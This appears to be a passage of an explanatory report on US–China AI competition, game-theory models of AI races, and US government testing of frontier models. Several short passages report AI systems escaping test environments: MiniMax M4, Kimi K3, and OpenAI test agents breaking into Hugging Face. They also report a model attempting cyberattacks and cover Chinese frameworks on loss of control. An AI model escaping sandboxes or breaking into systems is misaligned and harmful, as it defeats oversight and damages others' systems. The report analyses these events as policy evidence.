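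China's low spending may reflect constraints rather than low ambition, since American export controls keep the best chips from Chinese companies, which also have much less capital. ChinaTalk's believer says China would build clusters of 100,000 chips if it had the chips. The sceptic replies that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough in principle for several such clusters, but scattered them across small data centres, many of them underused. A government that thought AGI was close could have concentrated them.

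Chan found no sign of this in early 2026. China is building a national computing network, but he describes it as a long-term project to make better use of scattered resources, and the state has not taken over data centres from Alibaba or Tencent. The Wire China also reported no signs of major investment in a Manhattan-type project for AGI. Beijing could have imported more of Nvidia's H200 chips, but it limited purchases to protect its own chipmakers. That would make little sense for a government that expected the contest to be over in two years.

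China's mobilisation has centred on chips. Chan's testimony describes a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make almost the whole chip supply chain Chinese, and credits American restrictions with accelerating it. The Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to get past foreign controls. Chinese chips made up 41% of the domestic AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had held 90% or more before 2023. The party journal article *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI becomes, the more we need what?", 红旗文稿, 2026) names dependence on foreign training chips as a main bottleneck and praises China's ability to concentrate national resources on such problems. It also describes AI as a tool of production and denies that AI is a separate kind of mind.

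A self-sufficient chip industry would help China whatever its goals for AI, so building one doesn't show that China is already racing to superintelligence. It would, however, let China join such a race later.

### Secrecy and the armed forces

When Chan wrote in February 2026, leading Chinese companies were still publishing their most powerful models' weights, the numbers needed to run or modify a model. He took this as evidence against a race, since a government guarding a strategic advantage would want to keep the best models in the country. He said a shift towards closed models would be a warning sign.

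Something like that shift has begun. Alibaba has kept the stronger version of its latest flagship model closed, and Zhipu released the weights of GLM 5.3 in stages. In the *Global Times* article *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, Ma (2026) reports that MiniMax's M4 model broke modern cryptographic schemes that had no publicly known breaks during testing, and showed that it could chain software flaws to escape its test environment. MiniMax restricted some abilities in the public version and said it would provide them to a limited set of approved research institutions inside China.

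A careful company would handle a dangerous tool this way, but a government would also want a strategic weapon handled like this, so Chan's test no longer separates caution from rivalry very well. The companies cite safety as their reason, and Ma reports no government order behind their decisions. An order covering the whole industry, or delivery of the withheld abilities to the armed forces, would be much stronger evidence of a race.

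Military direction is the hardest sign to judge from public information. Chan told Congress that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for both defence and attack. The same is true of every large military, and it shows competition over weapons and intelligence more than a plan to build superintelligence. Gao Wen, who runs a major Chinese AI laboratory and once briefed Xi, came closer to describing a race in February 2025, when he called AI the "strategic commanding height in great power competition". He also wrote that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI. But he is a scientist writing in a newspaper, and his article doesn't show what the military has asked for.

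Outsiders can't see the Chinese government's classified budgets or its private instructions to companies, and they know little about laboratories' unreleased models. Chan argues that if Beijing were hiding an AGI programme, it would probably stop company bosses from talking about AGI. That isn't very persuasive, because a government could hide its own project and still let company bosses talk. Physical evidence is better because, as Katzke and Futerman argue, a superintelligence project would be hard to conceal. A project that borrowed capacity from many commercial data centres would be harder to spot, but also harder to run.

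The lack of visible signs is therefore decent evidence that China had no crash programme in early 2026. It is much weaker evidence of what Xi would do if he decided next year that AGI was near. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that Americans invented the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence fits the government's public plans fairly well, but fits Chinese executives' statements less well, since several have announced that they are aiming for AGI or beyond.

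### How China regulates AI while trying to lead in it

Chinese officials tend to treat "development" and "security" as goals to pursue together. After OpenAI's test agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the *Qiushi* website published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on who should take the blame for AI getting out of control. In it, 钟 (2026) argued for speeding up governance while developing AI, rather than refusing it, and criticised Europe for regulating so strictly that it hurt innovation and America for leaving safety to the market. The AI+ Initiative also combines the two aims. According to Geopolitechs, a publication on Chinese technology policy, it calls for AI legislation and better security assessments alongside its plans for growth.

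In China, national security includes the security of the Party. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that AI could be used for "cognitive warfare against China" and threaten its political system and ideology. He also said that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger the country's critical infrastructure. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) describes Beijing's more immediate fear that people will use AI to tear society apart. Fear of a rival therefore gives Chinese officials reasons to regulate AI as well as to speed up its development.

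China's 2023 rules on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, show how officials have balanced AI development with political control. The April draft would have required training data and output to be accurate. The final version, in July, required companies only to take effective steps to improve accuracy, and it exempted systems not offered to the public. It kept the political controls. Output still had to uphold "core socialist values", and services that could influence public opinion had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.

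Baidu had a demonstration version of its Ernie chatbot ready in March 2023 but, like other companies, waited months for approval. ChinaTalk's sceptic takes such delays as a sign that Beijing is not racing. The delays do show that officials will let a company lose time for the sake of control. But the rules hold up public release, and a laboratory can keep training more powerful models while it waits. The rules would also largely exempt a self-improving system that a company built purely for its own researchers.

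#### From chatbots to loss of control

Later guidance covers more of the dangers that worry AI safety researchers. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, first included loss of control in a safety framework in September 2024. That framework said future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. A 2025 version added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence. In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents. These tell developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and say that users should keep the final decision. Two months later Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control".

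VandeHei's claim that China doesn't get worked up about rogue AI is hard to reconcile with these documents. His claim may describe the public mood better than the regulators' plans, since officials have also dismissed American warnings of extinction as "fearmongering".

China has also set up bodies to study and test for these risks. In early 2025, Chinese universities and research institutes launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. It is a network of existing institutions, and its name joins safety and development, the two halves of the official formula. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities began building a standard test for large models in July 2026. It covers risks such as data leaks and made-up answers, which are more ordinary than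 loss of control. Officials have since announced plans for a law covering AI from development through use. If the law reached models that companies use only internally, it would close the gap left in 2023.

The complaint from Shanghai in July 2025 was that the American Action Plan had undercut Chinese advocates of guardrails. Two months later, China's internet regulator published stronger language on loss of control, and more guidance followed in 2026, so the advocates had clearly not lost the argument altogether. They might have won more without the American plan, but a single remark, passed on by an American critic of the race framing, is not enough to show that. Similar accounts from several Chinese officials, or drafts of the rules from before and after the plan, would be much stronger evidence.

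#### What the companies have done

Chinese companies were slow to show that they tested their models for safety. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis checked 857 models released by nine leading companies between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 had published safety results that could be matched to them, and only nine had those results by the day of release. The companies may have run tests without publishing the results, and the total includes models from years when AI could do much less harm. Nine in 857 is still a poor record for an industry whose regulator had been warning about loss of control since 2024.

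Chinese companies' safety practices improved noticeably in the autumn. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Tencent published an 81-page safety document for its Hy4 model, becoming the first major Chinese company to include outside evaluations of frontier risks. DeepSeek paid an outside evaluator to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control, and in early December it published a policy setting stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro after an earlier model, Kimi K3, got round the barriers of a British government test environment in August.

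Thorbecke attributes the change partly to the debate abroad and increasingly to pressure at home. She argues that the Party has little reason to let autonomous machines operate unchecked if they might weaken its hold on power. That motive doesn't depend on trust between Beijing and Washington, so it is more dependable than a promise made at a summit. But it is strongest for dangers officials can foresee. A Party that wants control above all might still approve a risky system if it believed the Americans were about to build one first.

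## Do models of races show that rivalry cuts safety?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game-theory model reduces a situation to a few players, their options and how much each player values each outcome. Analysts then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice.

In most game-theoretic models of AI races, rivalry reduces safety. But the modellers assume that precautions slow developers down, so their results can't show whether precautions slow real laboratories. The models are more useful for working out what would follow if they did, such as how much a lead could improve safety, when rules would help, and whether two rivals who both feared disaster would hold back.

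### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the resulting disaster ruins everyone.

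Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, which gives the follower a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking pays when

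*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, or equivalently *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of at most Δ/*e*, or full safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can set its safety level as high as 0.4 without losing the race, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If it tried 0.6, the follower could win with a safety level of almost 0.4, giving it an expected payoff of almost 0.4, compared with 0.3 from losing. Halving the enmity to 0.25 raises the leader's safety to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster to 20%.

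The lead of 0.2 is measured in units of safety, not months or computing power. A leader with that advantage could take precautions worth 0.2 and still draw level with a rival that took none. Nobody knows how many months of work that represents, so the formula can't be used to calculate how long a lead Washington needs. It does support the argument that a lead leaves room for caution. But halving the enmity improves safety exactly as much as doubling the lead, without requiring anyone to get ahead.

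In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) studied whether enmity could be reduced by a windfall clause, which is a promise by developers to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If every competitor pledged half the prize to causes that all of them valued as highly as their own profits, the effective enmity would halve, as in the example above, and it would fall by less if they valued the causes less. The promise has to come before the race is decided, because it works by making defeat less frightening. Aschenbrenner would offer China a share of the benefits only once an American victory was certain, which would be too late to make either side more careful during the race. An earlier offer might not be believable, since a winner could become powerful enough to break its promise.

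#### More knowledge and more competitors

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race in their model is more dangerous when teams know their own and each other's capabilities. For two teams at full enmity, with capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the model's formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if neither team knows either capability and 67% if both teams know both. Teams that discover they are nearly equal cut their precautions most. Halving the enmity lowers these chances to zero and about 42%, respectively.

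In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of winning. They also found that public knowledge of states' capabilities is usually less risky than each state knowing only its own. States that learn about each other may find that they are far apart and compete less, although they may also find that they are close and drastically cut safety.

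More competitors generally make the race more dangerous. With five teams instead of two, the chance of disaster in the full-enmity example rises to 80% without information and 83% with it. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors.

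Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reached a similar conclusion about competition using a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more of them on speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives. If the market is large enough, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. This gives some support to merging projects or limiting their number, though having fewer projects would also give more power to whoever ran them.

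### When rules help and when they hurt

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) asked when a government should intervene. They simulated a population of developers who compete in pairs over many rounds and tend to copy whoever is doing best. Careless developers move faster than careful ones (speed *s* rather than 1) but risk a setback that wipes out their gains.

When the prize is close and much larger than anything developers earn along the way, the need for rules depends on how likely carelessness is to cause a setback. If all developers are careless, they finish *s* times sooner, but each keeps its winnings only if it avoids a setback. They would therefore all do better by being careful if the probability of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/*s*. But a careless developer also takes the whole prize from a careful opponent, so carefulness spreads through the population only when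 the probability exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If carelessness makes developers 50% faster, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers choose safety anyway, so rules requiring it have no effect. Between 33% and 78%, they choose speed although all would be better off with safety, so rules help. Below 33%, rules hurt, because developers gain more from speed than they lose from setbacks. The range in which rules help is wider with more than two competitors.

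When the prize is far off, developers earn most of their money before reaching it and may instead be too cautious. In that case, Han and colleagues recommend that governments encourage risk-taking if the danger is low. People who expect AGI next year and people who expect it in decades could therefore use the same model to support opposite policies.

The 33% threshold should not reassure anyone about superintelligence, because Han and colleagues measure welfare by the competitors' average gains. A one-in-three chance of a setback may be acceptable if it means a company loses its investment, but hardly if it means people permanently lose control of AI. Even the versions in which competitors share the damage leave out everyone outside the race. The model suits ordinary commercial AI much better, and Han and colleagues' warning against regulating every race in the same way is sensible there.

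Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, changed who competes with whom. In the original model, all developers are equally connected. When a few have many connections and most have few, careless development becomes much less common and rules are less necessary. They suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry through a small, well-connected minority.

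#### People playing the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a similar game in pairs. In each round, players chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away. Each Unsafe choice raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

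The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the risk was higher, but players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%. People's general appetite for risk did not predict their choices either, but they were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also tended to choose it more than players who were ahead.

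The researchers chose the analyses that produced these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns need to be tested in a second experiment. The effect of being behind was weaker than the effect of the rival's last move, and its statistical significance depended on which other variables the analysis included. More importantly, every participant was in a race, so the experiment suggests what makes people reckless during a race but can't show that they would have been more careful without one.

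### How safety research could raise the risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) describes conditions in which safer technology makes a race more dangerous. In the model, two states learn about a risky military technology over time. At each stage, a state can wait, use a weaker version that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

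In an example with low enmity and one state ahead, neither state uses its most powerful version of a technology if each use carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster. Even if the states draw level, they use a weaker version. If safety research reduces the risk to just under 17%, both states use their most powerful versions at every stage, and the total chance of disaster rises because the technology is still dangerous. Further safety improvements then lower the total chance again.

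Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major powers had held back for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis by accident. A partial safety improvement might persuade a government to deploy them. Safety research still reduces the risk in a hostile race, because states with enough enmity will use the technology even if it isn't made safer. In the model, lower enmity never raises the total risk.

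Stafford's model also complicates the case for a large lead. In Armstrong's model with public information, a longer lead always allows more safety, but in Stafford's, a state that is behind and still has a fair chance of winning may gamble, especially if it dreads losing. Catching up might make it more careful, because it could then get the same performance from a technology it understood better. If it fell hopelessly behind, it would give up. By this reasoning, chip controls that left China well behind but still in the contest could make it more reckless. Whether they would depends on how much Chinese leaders think defeat would hurt them, which the model assumes as an input.

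### When a state would pause for its own sake

Fear of a disaster restrains a racer only if holding back would make the disaster less likely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which a catastrophe would hurt both rivals equally. For each side, the catastrophe counts equally against moving now and against waiting, so even a terrible one need not slow them down.

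Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, make the risk depend on whether the winner raced or paused, so restraint can pay. Two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause for maximum safety. Four quantities determine what they do:

- The capability gap is how far the leader is ahead.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser shares fully in the benefits of a safe win, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
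- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence is how bad losing control would be, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. It can be much larger than 1.
- Technological uncertainty is how unsure the states are about what it takes to build superintelligence. The greater it is, the less a lead guarantees victory.

Roussel and colleagues assume that a win by a state that paused carries no risk of catastrophe, while a win by one that raced carries a 15% risk. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. Respondents to an earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. Neither survey yields 15% directly, so the figure is a judgement, and a government that thought the risk was 1% would face different expected payoffs.

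The model has four possible "worlds". In Preemption both states race, and in Safe Harmony both pause. In Trust, each would pause if it expected the other to, so either both race or both pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses but the follower races, hoping to overtake it.

When the two states are level, the formulas in the paper's appendix give these thresholds for the cost of losing control:

| Winner's advantage | Technological uncertainty | Both race if the cost is below | Both pause if the cost is above |
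|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the two thresholds in each row, the states are in the world of Trust. A pause is easier when the winner's advantage is smaller, because states lose less by coming second, and when uncertainty is greater, because cutting corners is less likely to decide the contest.

A gap between the states can produce Subversion. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, the winner takes everything, uncertainty is 0.1 and the harm from losing control is 2. The leader then does better by pausing even if its rival races, although this cuts its chance of winning to about 62%. The follower does better by racing, because its chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%. A responsible leader would need some way to stop or reassure its rival, since pausing would not be enough to make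 the rival pause too.

Neither state is pausing, although the table implies that both already should be if human extinction is far more than nine times as bad as victory is good. Their leaders may think the danger is smaller than 15%, doubt that superintelligence is possible, or give more weight to the next election than to a distant catastrophe. The model gives no way to tell these explanations apart.

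Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm of losing control is rising, and point to open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit on AI safety in Britain and the founding of AI safety institutes. This is the weakest part of their case. The polls mostly measure public worry, while the model depends on how governments weigh a catastrophe against victory. Much of the official activity they cite dates from 2023 and 2024, including Biden's executive order, which has been revoked. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. These ties don't affect the algebra, but they are a reason to look closely at how the team chose the 15% and interpreted the trend.

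### When rivals would slow down together

The states in Roussel's model choose only once. Real rivals can watch each other and change course, which matters a great deal for pacing AI development. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh wrote *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) in response to the AI executives' calls for a slowdown in September 2026. The paper examines when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them.

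Each company chooses a speed between 0 and 1, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g* below 1. There is no risk while the more capable company stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, both companies face a hazard, a probability per unit of time that a disaster will end all their profits. A company's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

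The simplest case has a flat hazard, λ, which is the same however far capability has outrun safety. Suppose both companies start level, exactly at the limit of what is safe. If they pace together, they advance at speed *g* and their profits grow at *g*(α − β). If they race together, their profits grow faster, at α − β, but the hazard λ hangs over them. With future profits discounted at a rate *r*, and current profit set at 1, the values are:

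Pacing together: 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β))

Racing together: 1 / (*r* + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing once λ reaches (1 − *g*)(α − β). If *g* is 0.5 and α − β is 0.04 a year, that threshold is 0.02, or roughly a 2% chance of disaster a year. Racing would make profits grow by 4% a year instead of 2%, but a hazard at the threshold cancels out the difference.

This comparison shows which outcome the companies would prefer, but not whether they would reach it. Each company still has to decide what to do given what it expects from the other. Suppose α is 0.10 and β is 0.06. Fudenberg and Koh's results then work out as follows:

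- Below a hazard of 2% a year, the companies cannot sustain pacing, because either would gain by breaking away.
- From 2% to 5%, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Each company paces if it expects the other to respond in kind, and races if it expects the other to race regardless.
- Above 5%, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing in all circumstances is not.

With a flat hazard, the lower cutoff happens to equal the number in the payoff comparison. The upper cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, is higher because a leader loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. When both slow down, each loses some of its own growth but is hurt less by its rival's. A leader that slows down alone is not spared any of that harm, so it slows down only to escape a greater danger. If the hazard rises as capability moves further ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective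 hazard" that summarises the whole path of the race.

Between 2% and 5%, then, two companies could race towards a disaster that both would prefer to avoid, simply because each expected the other to keep racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, better safety research would help because it raises *g*, the speed at which companies can advance without danger. They then gain less by racing, so pacing becomes attractive at lower levels of danger. Stafford's result differs because safety research in that model makes a dangerous system more tempting to use.

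Whether companies pace or race also depends on where they start. If capability is already far enough ahead of safety, companies that would have paced from a safe position race instead, because they would give up too much profit waiting for safety to catch up, and the hazard would continue in the meantime. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but they built the model for companies, and a government would count losses other than profits. Counting the wider damage of a disaster would make pacing easier to sustain.

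#### Why hidden models make it harder

AI companies often use models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a delay between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the capability. A company that has promised to pace can then race in secret. If *g* is 0.5 and the delay is a year, the cheat gains half a year of full-speed progress before its rival notices. The rival can then start racing too, but it can't catch up if the cheat keeps going at full speed.

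Pacing fails at any delay if the danger is low, but can survive any delay if the danger is high enough. In between, it survives only if the delay is short enough. With the same numbers as before and future profits discounted at 8% a year, pacing would survive a delay of just over a year if the hazard were 2.2%, and about six years if it were 3%. Pacing is therefore most fragile when the companies only slightly prefer it to racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who work inside the companies and report on unreleased models could shorten the delay.

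Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), treats a decision to stop as permanent. When the danger is high, each firm wants to stop only if its rival stops too. If the firms can't observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each keeps going, hoping the other will stop first.

Openness therefore helps rivals in Fudenberg and Koh's models, although it made Armstrong's race more dangerous. Armstrong's teams choose their safety levels once, so they can use information only to judge how close the race is. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can use it to detect cheating and respond. Their models are the better guide to a pacing agreement that lasts years. Without any agreement, openness about capabilities could still make a race more dangerous, as Armstrong and colleagues feared.

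### What race talk could change

None of these models includes speeches or slogans, so race framing could affect their results only by changing something they do include. There are three likely candidates.

Most obviously, framing could raise enmity. If American officials came to see a Chinese success as twice as bad as they had thought, the leader in the first example would cut its safety from 0.8 to 0.4, even though the technology had not changed. Framing could also raise the perceived prize. In Roussel's model, two evenly matched states that put the harm from losing control at 1.2 might agree to pause when the winner's advantage is 0.7. If they come to believe that the winner takes everything, both race. In the extreme case, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that states that see coming second as infinitely bad have a reason to dismantle their safeguards.

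Beliefs about what the rival will do may matter even more. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, the same profits and the same danger can lead companies either to race or to pace, depending on what they expect of each other. Talk of a race could therefore bring about the one Ó hÉigeartaigh warns of, and a believable promise to slow down if the other side does could prevent it.

But someone still has to show that race talk changes these beliefs in the people who make decisions. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey experiment, a nationalist article barely changed American opinion, though officials who hear the argument every day might respond differently. Race talk could also make officials more afraid of losing control of AI, since those who become convinced that it is powerful enough to decide a war may also take more seriously the possibility that it will escape. If that fear grew faster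 than the fear of losing the race, a pause would become more likely.

The models' largest omission is domestic politics. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each country as a single rational actor, although its policy comes from many people playing what they call "nested games". They mention that America's four-year presidential cycle rewards short-term decisions. A president who expects to leave office in two years can take credit for a lead now, while a successor may have to deal with any disaster that follows. Companies can lobby against rules that would benefit the whole country, but a government can also pass a law that slows all of them at once.

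Nearly all of these models assume that spending on safety puts a competitor at a disadvantage. Stafford and colleagues concede that the most competitive weapon design may sometimes be the safer one in some respects. An army has little use for a drone that attacks its own side, and may pay for testing because it wants to win. The models also don't include a government body that tests AI on behalf of everyone else, so they can't show whether fear of a rival would lead officials to fund such a body or close it.

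## What has the US government built to check advanced AI?

The US government checks advanced AI mostly by testing models that companies agree to share. A small civilian office in the Commerce Department has led this work since the Biden administration, under three names. During 2026 the White House took closer control of that office and persuaded six companies to promise checks of their own. It also gave a leading part in testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks. Companies can refuse to take part. But the government used compulsion in June 2026, when an order under export law led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide for eighteen days.

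### An office with three names

Kamala Harris, then vice-president, announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, according to a timeline from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2024). The safety institute is part of NIST, the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements did not cover other leading companies or provide for telling the public about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

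According to NIST, the institute based its first strategy, in May 2024, on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. Its broad remit included risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, according to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024).

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists the center's duties. CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models, but would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would look for hidden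 backdoors in rivals' AI and report on the state of international competition. It would also represent American interests abroad, to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and ensure US dominance of international AI standards.

The 2025 remit no longer lists individual rights, so bias in software that sorts job applicants, which arguably fell under the 2024 remit, has no obvious place in it. It is harder to tell whether the remit covers loss of control. In 2025 an official could have said that nobody had demonstrated it, but that became harder to say in 2026, after companies' test agents broke into other people's systems.

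The new duties can also conflict. CAISI has to look for dangerous flaws in American models and argue abroad against strict rules for those models. If it publishes a serious flaw, it gives foreign regulators a reason to adopt the rules it is supposed to oppose.

Observers disagreed about how much the new name mattered. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the same core mission under a new name. The written mandate supports Carvao's view, but the daily work seems to have changed less. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cited two people familiar with CAISI who said it was still testing frontier models as it always had. CAISI's head of AI safety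 was Paul Christiano, who had once led OpenAI's work on alignment.

CAISI got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in autumn 2026, after Trump ordered the government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

### Little money, few reports and no permanent director

Congress gives the office $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Transformer's figure for 2026 is higher, at about $15 million, because it includes half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. Transformer says the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

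The difference may show in the results. The documents OpenAI and Anthropic published about GPT 5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported flaws that the companies did not publish, but outsiders cannot know.

CAISI lost two directors in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer reports that this was partly because the administration disliked Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would fill in. The office still had no permanent head in early November.

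The public also got less information about CAISI's work. In May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft. On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that White House officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out a new executive order on AI. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the *Journal*'s article, officials were increasingly worried that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would continue testing and share its results inside the government.

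The *Journal* relied on unnamed sources, but the Associated Press also reported in November that the office had stopped publishing its research. Despite the halt, NIST put a joint British and American assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 on its website in July. The testers found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, cites the assessment in a letter to Lutnick.

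Some secrecy is reasonable, because criminals could use a detailed report on what models can do to a computer network to choose which one to use. Officials can withhold the dangerous details and still publish the conclusions. Two weeks after the *Journal*'s article, Budd (2026), a Republican senator who supported a larger role for the NSA, asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued partly that CAISI had warned American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models by publishing its tests of DeepSeek. Khanna made a similar complaint in August. Under the administration's own AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to publish, where appropriate, evaluations of Chinese propaganda and censorship in AI models, but it had reportedly stopped releasing those findings. Members of both parties used competition with China as a reason for more openness about testing.

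NIST also began a separate testing programme in July, starting with quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). The programme compares how well AI systems perform, so it doesn't replace published tests of how dangerous they are.

### Executive Order 14409

CAISI's reports had to wait for Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. He had planned to sign a stronger version on 21 May but rejected it a few hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (BGR, 2026) describes these events from a lobbying firm's point of view. Trump said that day that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" (quoted in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned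 Signing*, binarybreakaway, 2026). The final order gives the government up to 30 days to examine a new model, whereas an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90.

The text of the order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mainly about hacking. For a company with a new model, the process would work like this:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, develop classified benchmarks. These are secret tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The agencies also set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
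2. The company may ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
3. If the model is covered, the company may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before anyone else outside gets it.
4. The company and the government together choose "trusted partners" to have the model next. They are meant to use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks.
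5. The company releases the model to the public when it chooses. The order sets no minimum period for the trusted partners to work in and gives nobody the power to stop a release.

The early access is supposed to let defenders use a model to find and repair security holes, such as those in hospital software, before criminals have the same model. The order therefore also sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where companies and agencies can coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs.

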